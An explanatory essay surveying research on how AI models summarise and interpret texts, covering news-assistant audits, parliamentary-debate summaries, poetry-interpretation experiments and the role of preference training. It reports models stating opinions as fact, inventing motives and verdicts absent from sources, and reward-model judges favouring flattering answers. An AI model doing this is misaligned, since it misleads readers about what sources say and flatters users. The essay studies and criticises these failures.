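In journalism, who made a claim is often as important as the claim itself. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos collected 300 documents about the proposed American ban on TikTok: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They put five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases, to ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from uploaded documents. They asked each question with 10, 100 and all 300 documents available, except in ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100. One researcher then checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence.

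Twelve answers (30%) contained at least one hallucination, meaning a statement without support in the documents. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often, they presented a person's opinion as fact, as when a senator's view at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. Some answers hedged with "is seen as" without saying by whom, which makes this attribution drift harder to notice.

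The paper reports errors in 4 of 10 answers from Gemini and 6 of 15 from ChatGPT, but it also says that ChatGPT was the tool with only 10 answers, so the two counts appear to be swapped. The average number of errors per faulty answer and the share of severe errors support this, because both fit a total of 36 errors, which is possible only if Gemini had six faulty answers and ChatGPT four. Both rates are 40% either way. NotebookLM had two faulty answers out of 15, and Hagar and colleagues credit its citations for the lower number. With so few answers, all on one topic and checked by one person, the difference could be due to chance.

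The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, carried out a much larger audit with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news, and asked them to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant problems with separating opinion from fact in 6% of them. The rate was similar for the four assistants (6% to 8%) but varied from 1% to 17% between broadcasters, perhaps because some journalists were stricter.

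The examples include several kinds of misattribution. Copilot stated as fact a politician's view, given in a Czech Radio interview, that NATO membership gives "the best security guarantees in modern history". ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with the views of Ukraine's economy minister. Gemini named the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, although SVT had only reported on the criticism.

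When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about this on the site of Georgia's public broadcaster, yet concluded that "according to 1tv.ge" he had not. A language model could likewise attribute an opinion to an essayist who declines to answer a question.

A few of the audit's sources were satirical, which is the closest it comes to figurative writing. A Radio France humorist wrote that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could now provoke hostility. Perplexity repeated this almost word for word in an otherwise factual answer, without indicating that it came from a comic column. Gemini did the same with a comic radio segment when it answered the question about Musk.

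In the audit, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, but that category includes missing and irrelevant links, so it doesn't measure attribution drift. The relevant part of the category is attribution to a named source, which the journalists found to be wrong or impossible to verify in 54% of Gemini's answers.

### Purposes and verdicts that the source does not contain

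Other additions resemble the framings in the bullet list about "The Sick Rose", such as "The poem is a warning to young readers". The tools that Hagar and colleagues tested described one article as "written for a general audience" and a court filing as "intended for legal practitioners". Neither description had any basis in the document, though both sound plausible. The researchers had asked about arguments and court cases, so the tools added these descriptions unprompted. The paper does not count them separately from the opinions restated as facts, so we can't tell how common they were.

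In the worst cases, a tool added a motive that was not in the source. For example, ChatGPT described the possible ban as American lawmakers' response to Chinese policy, but the cited document did not mention this.

The EBU audit measured a similar problem it called "editorialization", the use of words that imply a judgment and are not in the cited source. Journalists found a significant case in 6% of the answers that referred to their organization's reporting (141 of 2,221). Gemini had the highest rate, at 11%. ChatGPT wrote that Donald Trump had used "simplistic, even flawed" methods to set tariffs and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. The judgment may be reasonable, but readers would have thought it was RTBF's.

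Assistants also tended to end with a judgment. ChatGPT closed one answer on the tariffs with a sentence that began "In summary" and referred to "exaggerated figures and a controversial calculation method". It gave no source for this sentence, though nearly everything before it came from Radio France. A closing sentence like this could easily give an undecided essay a conclusion.

These rates are far lower than the overgeneralization rates for most of the models that summarized medical abstracts, but the figures can't be compared directly. The audit counted only problems that journalists considered significant, while the abstract study counted any change of tense. The assistants also used sources they had found to answer questions, rather than summarizing a text that a user supplied, and no people answered the same questions for comparison. The models are now more than a year old, but the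 EBU was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

### Disputes that become agreement

A summary can report every claim accurately, attribute each one to the right person, and still change an argument by leaving out most of one side. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) looked for this in summaries that two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku, wrote of European Parliament debates from 2006 to 2008.

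The method gives each provision under debate a strength between 0 and 1. A provision starts at 0.5, and arguments for or against it move it up or down. Each speaker's argument starts at 0.2, though other speakers can strengthen or weaken it. Two supporting arguments with strengths *a* and *b* combine to give *a* + *b* − *ab*, further ones join in the same way, and opposing arguments combine by the same rule. The strength of the provision is then

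> 0.5 + 0.5 × (combined support − combined opposition)

Suppose three speakers support a provision and three oppose it, each with a strength of 0.2. Support and opposition each come to 0.488, so the provision stays at 0.5. If a summary keeps all three supporters but only one opponent, opposition falls to 0.2 and the provision rises to 0.64, which makes a disputed proposal look fairly popular even though nothing in the summary is false.

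The two models' summaries of a debate on globalization did this to several provisions. The table shows four from the sample that the paper reports.

| Provision | Full debate | Sonnet's summary | Haiku's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 14 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.89 |

Provision 15 called for the European Union to continue its program for better regulation. The method found six sentences in Sonnet's summary that opposed it and only one in Haiku's. Haiku also wrote that "the consensus seemed to be" that Europe must invest in education, research and innovation. But Sonnet's summary of the same debate includes a member who thought that the money politicians spend is nearly always wasted, so Haiku attributed to the whole chamber a view that only part of it held.

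Cunningham and colleagues also report the share of provisions that stayed on the same side of 0.5 in the summary, which ranged from 19% to 53%. This measure makes the summaries look worse than they were, because it counts a move from 0.50 to 0.52 as a failure. A fairer test is whether the strength stayed within 0.1 of the original. In Sonnet's summaries, it did for 52% of provisions in one debate and 40% in the other. In Haiku's, it did for 30% in the first debate and none in the second.

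The study scored only two debates, and the scores depend on Claude Haiku 4.5's judgment of which sentences support or oppose a provision. On a separate set of examples, the model matched the experts' labels 68% of the time. Some of its choices are doubtful. For example, it counted Haiku's sentence about education and research as support for the program for better regulation, which is a different subject. Experts often found the task difficult too, and agreed with each other on about 77% of the examples.

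Ordinary similarity scores did not reveal the problem. All four summaries had a BERTScore of 0.82 to 0.84, whether or not they kept the opposition.

### Essays that avoid a position

None of these studies tested summaries of personal essays, opinion pieces or philosophical prose, and none compared a request for bullet points with a request for a paragraph. Peters and Chin-Yee excluded opinion pieces and commentaries when they chose their abstracts. The prompt for the parliamentary debates included an instruction not to use lists.

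Hedged research is an imperfect substitute for deliberately vague essays in studying how models summarize. A scientist who writes that a drug "may" help has a definite claim in mind but limited evidence for it. A summary that drops "may" overstates the claim, but still gets the subject and the direction of the effect right. An essayist who leaves a question open may have no firmer claim in mind, so a summary that states one may have invented it.

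The vagueness of an essay may also not be visible in any single sentence. Suppose a personal essay contains these lines:

> I sold my mother's house in March. My brother says I had no choice. I still have the key.

A model might summarize the three sentences as "The author regrets selling the house, although it was necessary." Each original sentence is a plain statement with no hedge to drop, and the uncertainty comes from reading them together. "It was necessary" turns the brother's opinion into a fact, which a checker looking for attribution drift would catch. "Regrets" is harder to catch. Many readers would also infer regret from the kept key, but the writer may have kept it out of defiance or forgotten to return it.

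The three markers of a broadened claim would be little help here. The summary makes no generic statement and recommends nothing. It is in the present tense, but so is "The author still has the key", and people normally summarize literature in the present tense. A test based on tense would flag almost every summary of an essay, including good ones.

These methods fit academic writing in the humanities poorly. Thelwall wanted to compare abstracts, discussions and conclusions, but got scores for all three from only 193 of the 1,217 articles in the journal *Humanities*. Essays for general readers seldom have any of these sections.

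The findings on attribution probably carry over best, because essayists also quote people and report views they don't share. A philosopher may spend pages making the best case for an opponent's position before rejecting it, and a summary could easily present that position as the philosopher's own. A philosophical dialogue is much like a parliamentary debate, so a model might leave out enough of one side to make the other appear to win.

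The wording of the request may also matter. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when a question asked which of two approaches looked more promising, since the question assumes that one of them does. "What is the main argument of this essay?" similarly assumes that the essay has one. Bullet points could add to the problem by separating a claim from the name or objection that accompanied it. Researchers could test this by giving models the same essays with both kinds of request and asking the essayists which summaries commit them to something they had left open.

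## How readers respond to a model's interpretation of a poem

When a model narrows a poem to one reading, the effect depends on whether readers adopt that reading, argue with it or ignore it. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving readers one, three or no interpretations by GPT-4o. They preregistered the experiment by recording their plan for the main analysis in advance.

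### An experiment with three poems

The researchers recruited 400 American adults online and chose three poems that people without special training could follow: Linda Pastan's "Love Poem", Marilyn Nelson's "Dusting" and Langston Hughes's "Theme for English B". Participants first read each poem alone. They then picked out a distinctive word or phrase, a line that revealed the poet's perspective and an element of style, and explained how each contributed to the poem's meaning or message. During this second step, 115 participants could see one GPT-4o interpretation, 144 could see three, and 141 had no help. GPT-4o had been given the same instructions as the participants, so each interpretation was a complete answer to their task.

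Two graders with English degrees scored the explanations from 1 to 5 for depth and insight. Compared with no interpretation, scores were 0.87 points higher with one and 0.59 points higher with three. Participants also rated their enjoyment of each poem and their confidence in interpreting it from 1 to 7. Enjoyment rose only in the group with one interpretation. The table separates people who had taken at least one college humanities course ("experienced") from those who hadn't.

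| Readers | GPT-4o interpretations | Quality (1–5) | Enjoyment (1–7) | Confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | None | 1.62 | 5.36 | 5.34 |
| Inexperienced | One | 2.56 | 5.96 | 5.92 |
| Inexperienced | Three | 2.15 | 5.33 | 5.35 |
| Experienced | None | 1.68 | 5.63 | 5.85 |
| Experienced | One | 2.47 | 5.86 | 5.92 |
| Experienced | Three | 2.33 | 5.41 | 5.31 |

The gain in enjoyment came from the inexperienced readers. Among experienced readers, neither kind of help had a significant effect on enjoyment, and being shown three interpretations lowered their confidence. But readers needed only one humanities course to count as experienced, and the two groups explained the poems about equally well without help.

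### Why three interpretations did less

A summary can list several readings, like the third version of "The Sick Rose", instead of settling on one. But participants who could see several interpretations often didn't look at them all. The page displayed one in full and put the other two behind buttons. Counting each participant's work on each poem as one case, people did not view all three in 54% of cases, and in 42% they saw only the one already displayed.

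Participants who opened all three interpretations wrote better explanations than those who opened only the first (2.46 against 1.91), but were less confident (5.20 against 5.53). Since people chose how many to open, these differences may reflect the kind of person who opens more. Their comments suggest some felt outclassed. One wrote that GPT-4o had covered the poem in such depth that nothing was left to say. Another deliberately avoided the extra interpretations and called the AI "a threat that I had to do better than".

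Lower confidence in one's own reading can be a reasonable response to learning that a poem supports several. The rating doesn't distinguish this response from discouragement, although the comments point mostly to discouragement.

The three interpretations didn't necessarily conflict, either. The researchers asked GPT-4o for distinct answers, and it discussed different features of the poem in each, but analyses of different phrases can support the same overall reading. A sentence saying that some readers see a dying flower in "The Sick Rose" and others a sexual encounter takes a few seconds to read and gives the reader two different readings to choose between. The experiment is therefore better evidence against giving people three finished answers to their own assignment than against mentioning a second reading in a summary. It also didn't test interfaces designed to contrast readings.

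### What readers took from the model

The speaker of Pastan's "Love Poem" wants to write a love poem like a rushing creek. GPT-4o picked out the phrase "dangerous banks" and added a piece of advice. It wrote that the creek's edge can be seen as a metaphor for boundaries within a relationship, and that the poet is suggesting the reader "should be cautious". One participant reworded this answer and kept the advice. Another chose the phrase "every scruple" and wrote that love, like the water, sweeps away doubts and careful thinking.

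The graders gave the reworded answer 4 out of 5 for interpretation, the same as GPT-4o's, and gave the answer about scruples 2. GPT-4o's explanation was more detailed, and the scale rewards detail. But reading the poem as advice to be cautious fits poorly with a creek that carries off every scruple. If we check one passage against another, as Eco recommended, the participant with the lower score may have been the better reader. The participant who followed the model adopted the argument it had imposed on the poem and got a higher mark for doing so.

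To see how common this borrowing was, the researchers matched each sentence of a participant's answer with the most similar sentence in the GPT-4o text the participant could see. They then calculated the share of words in the participant's sentence that also appeared in the matching one. "High overlap" below means a share above 57%.

| Group and overlap with GPT-4o's text | Share of cases | Quality (1–5) | Enjoyment (1–7) |
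|---|---|---|---|
| One interpretation: identical | 15% | 3.56 | 4.96 |
| One interpretation: high overlap | 25% | 2.38 | 6.00 |
| One interpretation: low overlap | 59% | 2.30 | 6.12 |
| Three interpretations: identical | 14% | 3.36 | 5.16 |
| Three interpretations: high overlap | 31% | 2.40 | 5.30 |
| Three interpretations: low overlap | 55% | 1.87 | 5.47 |
| No help | – | 1.65 | 5.49 |

By a rough estimate, copying accounts for a fifth of the improvement in quality with one interpretation and almost a third with three. Leaving out the identical answers lowers the average from 2.52 to about 2.32 in the first group and from 2.25 to about 2.06 in the second. The rest of the improvement came from people who wrote at least partly in their own words.

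The overlap is also partial evidence that readers' interpretations converged. Everyone in the one-interpretation group saw the same text for a given poem, so readers who copied it in full gave identical answers. Readers copied the full text in about 53 cases, roughly 18 per poem. People working alone would almost never write the same explanations word for word.

But someone completing a paid task may paste in an answer without believing it. The reworded answers are better evidence of influence, though the measure also counts common words and the standard phrases of the answer format. Zhi and colleagues don't report how much the unaided participants' answers overlapped with GPT-4o's text, which would have provided a baseline. They also don't compare participants' answers with each other to see whether GPT-4o made them more alike.

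The researchers did not measure whether participants still saw the poems as open to other readings afterwards. They did not ask what else a poem might mean, and the instruction to explain its "meaning or message" could have discouraged participants from considering other meanings. The graders scored GPT-4o's interpretations for quality but did not check whether they were narrower than the poems. A follow-up experiment could ask people to list the readings they find plausible before and after they see the model's, since they might enjoy a poem more even if they found fewer readings plausible.

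The interpretations may have drawn attention away from the poems. Participants without help had their cursor over the poem for 13.5% of the time, compared with just under 10% in both groups that had help. This is a crude measure, because people can read a poem with the cursor somewhere else.

### One interpretation under every poem

Zhi and colleagues based the one-interpretation condition on poetry websites that print an AI interpretation below the text. Their example is AllPoetry's page for "Love Poem", one of the poems in the experiment.

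Another site, Storgy, offers 2,465 poems with a six-section analysis of each, and labels the commentary as AI-generated. According to its *Sources & methodology* page, Claude Sonnet writes the summary and line-by-line analysis in a fixed format, software checks the format, and GPT-4o mini rewrites stiff or repetitive phrasing. Neither of the last two steps checks whether the poem supports the interpretation, and a rewrite that aims for short, concrete prose could easily remove a "perhaps". Elsewhere the site describes its commentary as "reviewed editorially", but the methodology page lists only these two automatic steps as controls on the analysis of a poem.

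Storgy has two pages on Blake's poem. *The Sick Rose by William Blake* says that a worm sneaks in and "devours" a rose, and that Blake uses the two as symbols of how hidden, corrupt desires can spoil something. *Sick Rose by William Blake* has a differently worded summary but also describes the worm's love as a corrupting force. Both pages name "Beauty" as the core theme. Reading the poem as being about corruption is reasonable, since it calls the worm's love dark and secret, but the summaries present this reading as Blake's intention. Someone who compared the two pages might take their agreement as confirmation, although the site uses the same process for both.

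Study guides by people can be more open to different readings without being much longer. LitCharts' *The Full Text of “The Sick Rose”* calls the poem one of Blake's "most hotly contested". It gives beginners a starting point by explaining what follows *if* the rose stands for natural beauty, then adds that the rose's fate may also represent the corruption of innocence. But it calls the destruction of beauty "inevitable", much like the invented bullet list about the poem. Tearle (2016) poses several ideas as questions, such as whether the worm is guilty of a jealous love for the rose, and calls a Freudian analysis "tenable".

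Storgy tells students that its analyses are no substitute for close reading. The experiment provides only limited evidence about whether visitors follow that advice, because its participants had to read the poem before they saw any interpretation, whereas a visitor to a website can start with the summary.

### Gatsby explains the green light

The example of the chatbot that explained the green light in *The Great Gatsby* comes from Sal Khan's 2023 TED talk, *How AI Could Save (Not Destroy) Education*. Khan founded the online education organization Khan Academy, and the chatbot is its tutor, Khanmigo. Khan describes a student called Saanvi who was writing a report on the novel and wondered why Gatsby keeps looking at the light. She had found plenty of commentary online, but none of it resonated with her, so she had Khanmigo play Gatsby and asked him.

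Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that the reply settled an open symbol, but the reply linked the light to Gatsby's dreams and desires as well as to Daisy and the past. A longer version in The Boston Globe's *To prepare students for an AI world* (2025) adds the elusiveness of the American Dream. That addition puts a critic's view of the novel in Gatsby's voice, so a student could come away thinking that Gatsby understands his own story the way critics do.

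The role-play also differs from how Khanmigo teaches elsewhere in the talk. When a student asks for the answer to a math problem, the tutor asks what the next step should be. In a prototype reading exercise, it asks why an author chose a particular word. When it played Gatsby, however, it answered Saanvi's question directly. It could have stayed in character and asked her what she thought Gatsby saw across the water.

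Saanvi went on to talk at length with "Mr. Gatsby" and apologized at the end for taking up his time. Khan doesn't show the rest of the conversation, so it's unclear whether she questioned or accepted the explanation. ASU Prep's *Online Learning With Artificial Intelligence*, an account from her school's partner organization, says she "got her answers". Both accounts promote the technology, and neither shows what she wrote in her report.

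### The case for a settled reading

Saanvi's searches had already given her several interpretations, and they hadn't helped. A beginner may need one clear reading to see how a symbol can work, and can look for others later. Zhi and colleagues' results give this argument some support, since inexperienced readers gained most from a single interpretation. Participants said it prompted them to go deeper and helped them check their own ideas. But the experiment didn't test beginners afterward without this help, so it can't show whether they became better at reading the next poem alone.

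Gur-Arieh and colleagues make the opposing argument that a clear interpretation could remove a struggle that helps people learn. They draw on research on "desirable difficulties", tasks that teachers deliberately leave hard for that reason. Zhi and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a website waits until the reader has spent some time with the poem, then offers a starting point instead of a full analysis. They did not test either change, since every group read the poem first and every interpretation was complete.

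A definite thesis is also easier to disagree with than a list of possibilities. A skeptical reader can look to the creek in the poem for evidence against "the poet advises caution in love," but has nothing to dispute in "the poem explores the complexity of love." In the one-interpretation group, most answers had low overlap with GPT-4o's text, and the people who wrote them enjoyed the poems most. Some of them may have disagreed with the interpretation, but the low overlap could also mean that they wrote about a different phrase.

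But readers have to recognize an interpretation as one before they can disagree with it. Storgy prints its sentence about hidden, corrupt desires under the heading "What this poem is about". The same sentence would be just as useful to a beginner, and easier to question, under a heading such as "One way to read this poem".

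## Why training may favour settled meanings, and what prompts and retraining can change

A better heading can help readers question a model's interpretation, but it doesn't change that interpretation. To change the summaries, it helps to know why models settle on one meaning. Post-training is a plausible cause, because it rewards the answers people prefer, and people may prefer a summary that tells them what a poem means. Experiments support parts of this explanation, but none has traced the full path from people's preferences to a thesis in a summary.

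### How preference training works

Developers collect pairs of answers to the same request and ask people to choose the better one. They use these choices to train a *reward model*, which takes a request *Q* and an answer *R* and returns a score, *W*(*Q*, *R*). Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the usual formula for the probability that answer *R*₁ beats answer *R*₂:

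> P(*R*₁ beats *R*₂) = σ(*W*(*Q*, *R*₁) − *W*(*Q*, *R*₂))

The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns the difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The final stage can turn a mild preference into a fixed habit. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of training data and found that when only one of two answers had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. By the formula, this is a lead of 0.64 points. If two answers differed in nothing else, a model that learned only to raise its score would write the list every time. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, which weakens this effect.

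### What reward models favor

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested whether reward models favor confidence by attaching a high confidence score to one copy of an answer and a low score to another. The reward models consistently favored the copy with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad. But the test changed only the score at the end of the answer, so it didn't measure whether reward models also favor confident wording, such as "does" in place of "may".

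The reward used in training can also change how confident a model becomes. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained small models on math problems under a range of reward schemes. Schemes near one end of the range generally made the models more overconfident. Schemes based on the Brier score, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, left one Qwen model's stated confidence close to its accuracy. These schemes need a correct answer to compare with the model's, and an open-ended poem doesn't have one.

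The evidence about formatting is stronger. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took answers that contained lists or bold text, removed the formatting, and had GPT-4 Turbo and six open models choose between the two versions. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time. Six of the seven models favoured bold text and five favoured lists. GPT-4 Turbo chose bold text 89.5% of the time and lists about 76% of the time.

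When they also added examples that favored lists, equal to 0.7% of the original training data, a reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. They then used several reward models to train an assistant based on Llama 3. It wrote more lists and bold text than before, even with a reward model whose training data contained neither format.

People share some of this preference. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, but their preferences differed from those of the majority of human judges in only about 15% of cases. A list also doesn't have to state a thesis. For example, "A speaker tells a rose that it is sick" would be an accurate bullet point. The format might encourage a thesis because each bullet has to make sense alone, but neither study looked at that.

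Another of their results complicates the idea that reward models favor settled meanings. The researchers compared specific answers with vague ones that made many broad claims, such as that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". The reward models favored the vague answers much more than people did, and their preferences differed from the human majority's in over half the cases. Most of the questions were about language-processing research, but if the same preference applied to poetry, training might favor "The poem explores the complexity of love" over "Blake argues that sexual shame corrupts love." A vague sentence can still impose a theme, as "The poem is a meditation on corruption" does.

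Flattery matters when the user supplies the thesis. Three commercial models acting as judges chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A developer who used such judges in training might produce an assistant that readily finds grief in any poem the user says is about grief.

### Whether training narrows the range of answers

Training could also favor settled meanings by making every answer similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is a prominent paper on this concern. In its main example, 25 models each answered the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times. The paper reported that the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

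Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using 15 newer models and almost the same prompt. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%, along with many rarer images. They also examined 2,150 answers the original team had collected from 43 models, where the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. A single image dominated both sets, so the description of two clusters was wrong. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

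The original paper counted two answers as converging if their similarity score was above 0.8, as 61.2% of pairs did in one test. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8, because both answers responded to the same prompt. The convergence was real but smaller than it had seemed. Neither team had a human comparison, so the results don't show whether models converge more than people, who have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online but suspected that models had written most of them.

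They measured variety with the *effective number* of images, which is the number of equally common images that would give the same spread:

> effective number = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of image *i*. For answers that gave a single metaphor, the result was 1.86. The same measure would work for summaries. If 40 of 50 summaries described "The Sick Rose" as a poem about lost innocence and 10 described it as one about sexual guilt, the effective number would be 1.65. This would be evidence that models narrow the poem only if people's summaries scored higher.

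*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared book reviews by five models with reviews that people had posted on Goodreads by 2017, before models could have written them. Some models covered nearly the full range of topics that people raised, but they gave too little space to the rarer perspectives. However, a book review expresses an opinion, and no one expects a summary to include every reader's opinion.

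Neither the metaphor reanalysis nor the book-review study compared a model before and after post-training, so neither can show that post-training caused the narrowing. LALA did compare base and post-trained models, but its base models produced almost no usable interpretations, so the comparison doesn't show whether post-training was the cause.

### The request and the study guides

A request for "key points" may be enough to make a model invent a thesis, even without preference training, and a person given the same request might invent one too. In *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, people's story summaries were about as open to dispute as the models', which suggests that some of the problem comes from the task.

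Study guides are another possible cause, because many web pages print a famous poem and then explain what it means. A base model that has learned to predict such pages could follow a poem with a statement of its theme even without preference training. A model trained on PoemSum, whose reference summaries come from such a site, would learn to do this more directly.

Researchers could test these explanations against each other by giving unpublished poems to a base model and its post-trained version. Because base models don't reliably follow instructions, the researchers would put each poem above the heading "Description" or "Key points" and let the model continue. They would ask the post-trained model for a description and for key points. The table shows how many invented theses each explanation predicts.

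| Main cause | Base model, "Description" | Base model, "Key points" | Post-trained model, description | Post-trained model, key points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Few | Few | Many | Many |
| The request | Few | Many | Few | Many |
| Study guides | Many | Many | Many | Many |

The causes could also combine, and the results might then fall between these patterns. No published study seems to have run this experiment.

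### Prompts that keep ambiguities

The easiest remedy is to ask for a different kind of summary. *Exploration of Summarization by Generative Language Models to Enhance Automated Scoring* (Hua, Jiao and Wang, 2025) used GPT-5 models to condense longer student essays for automatic marking, because its scoring models could read only 512 tokens. The instructions included an unusually direct one, "Do not infer or resolve ambiguities—mirror them," and also told the GPT-5 models to keep each writer's level of certainty and add no interpretations.

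The study didn't measure the effect of the instruction about ambiguity. Every version of the prompt included it, and nobody checked whether the summaries had followed it. The study instead measured how well the automatic scores agreed with human scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Its best system reached 0.888, compared with 0.822 for the best system in an earlier study, but that system also used extra essays from outside the dataset and features such as spelling errors.

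The prompt would also need changes before anyone used it on a poem. Its first instruction is to identify the thesis, which makes sense for argumentative essays but would encourage the model to invent one for "The Sick Rose". Its sample summary contains firm conclusions about climate change and farming, and the original essay appears only as a placeholder. The prompt therefore includes no example of a summary that preserves an ambiguity in the original.

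The prompt and condensation below are illustrations, not experimental results.

> Shorten this poem. Do not state a thesis, moral or audience unless the poem does. Keep its level of certainty. If a phrase has more than one meaning, quote it or give each meaning. Do not explain symbols.

A condensation that follows these instructions might read:

> A speaker tells a rose that an invisible worm "has found out" its bed and that his "dark secret love" is destroying it.

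Unlike the earlier description, this version keeps both senses of "found out". It has 23 words and the poem has 34. It omits the storm and the "crimson joy", so a reader would miss much of the poem's mood, but including them would make it about as long as the poem. Quoting works well for short phrases, but it can't preserve an ambiguity that runs through a whole story, such as whether the ghosts in *The Turn of the Screw* are real. For that, a user would have to prompt the model to say what the story leaves open.

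Evidence from other tasks suggests that prompts can help but are unreliable. Asking some models to avoid inaccuracies made them broaden scientific claims more often, while instructions to match claims to evidence reduced overstatement in research reports. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for startling imagery without clichés reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Their task also differs from summarizing, since it involved writing metaphors rather than condensing them.

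### Contrasting readings as a design

A designer can also build several readings into the output. In *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (September 2026), Razeghi suggests this for law, education and other fields where people have to justify their interpretations. One example is a program that gives three readings of a Shakespeare sonnet. The romantic reading emphasizes love and beauty, the political one power and gender, and the third, which follows the philosopher Jacques Derrida, questions whether the sonnet has any fixed meaning.

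Razeghi sets conditions to prevent the same reading from appearing three times in different words. Two readings count as distinct only if they differ in at least one of these ways:

- They lead to different conclusions that affect the user's judgment.
- They cite different passages, or use the same passage to support different claims.
- They depend on different background assumptions, such as a school of criticism.

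The system begins each reading by stating its assumptions, and labels each claim as either supported by a cited passage or going beyond the text. It also lists the ambiguous phrases, gives at least two meanings for each, and marks any later claim that depends on one of those meanings. For "The Sick Rose", the list could include "found out", which can mean "located" or "exposed". A claim that the poem is about exposure and shame would then carry a note that it assumes the second meaning.

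These rules address a weakness in the opening section's third condensation of "The Sick Rose", which named several readings without giving evidence for any. But in the sonnet example, the approaches are chosen before anyone has read the sonnet. A program that always supplies a political reading will do so even for a poem that barely supports one. It can also meet the citation rule too easily, since nearly every reading of Blake's poem can cite "dark secret love". A more useful rule would require each reading to explain a passage that another reading explains poorly.

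Razeghi's proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment, so the sonnet program is not evidence that the design works on literature. Readers may also ignore the alternative interpretations, as many did when they had to click buttons to see GPT-4o's second and third.

### Training a model to give several answers

Unlike prompts and page designs, training changes the model itself. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small Qwen model to list the possible interpretations of a question and answer each one. In their main example, a passage describes several states that ruled Silesia, a region of central Europe. The user first asks when Bohemia ruled it, then asks "What other state ruled it?" The answer could be Greater Moravia, the early Polish state or the Holy Roman Empire.

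The model received a different reward for each kind of question:

> Ambiguous question: correct answers found ÷ all correct answers
>
> Clear question: correct answers found ÷ all answers given

A model that named two of the three states would get 2/3. If it gave the one right answer to a clear question along with a wrong one, it would get 1/2. Answers to the questions about passages could get partial credit based on how many words they shared with the correct answer.

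Training required only questions with lists of acceptable answers, not written explanations of the ambiguity. The researchers used two sets of examples, one with 741 ambiguous and 5,727 clear questions about passages, and the other with 1,026 ambiguous and 2,380 clear requests to search databases. They repeated the ambiguous examples until they outnumbered clear ones three to one. The table shows how often each model found every correct answer to an ambiguous question.

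| | Questions about passages | Database requests |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, prompt only | 45.5% | 3.8% |
| Much larger model, prompt only | 45.5% | 18.3% |
| Small model, trained to imitate correct answers | 20.3% | 58.8% |
| Small model, trained with the rewards | 61.0% | 74.1% |

The trained model also did better on a set of database requests it hadn't trained on, finding every answer 49% of the time, compared with 9% for the untrained version. Generating many separate responses was less effective at recovering the missing interpretations. This is some evidence against the idea that a model's probabilities already capture a poem's ambiguity and that generating more answers would reveal it.

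The trained model still found ambiguity where there was none. On clear questions about passages, only 41% of the answers it gave were correct, almost the same as before training. This may be partly because the reward for ambiguous questions doesn't penalise wrong answers. A model that gave all three rulers of Silesia and two invented ones would still get the full reward.

Nobody has tried this method on literary text. It deals with ambiguity in the user's question, but a request to summarize "The Sick Rose" can be clear even though the poem is ambiguous. To adapt the method, researchers would need a list of acceptable readings for each poem. If they used the University of Murcia's nine readings, a summary that gave three of them would score 1/3, and a new, well-supported reading would score nothing. The reward would push the model toward listing published readings.

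Changing the reward model may be a simpler option. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of answers in which one version was made artificially vague, padded or otherwise biased and marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Researchers could make similar pairs from summaries by adding an invented moral to one version of each. This is also untested on literature, though the experiments on lists suggest that a few examples can have a large effect.

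### Combining opinions that conflict

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, try to stop models from smoothing over disagreement between film critics. Their January 2026 method works out the overall verdict before a model writes the summary:

1. A model records whether each critic liked aspects of the film such as its plot, script and pacing.
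2. A formula finds the overall verdict that differs least from the critics' verdicts taken together.
3. A model turns this verdict into sentences and then into a short summary.

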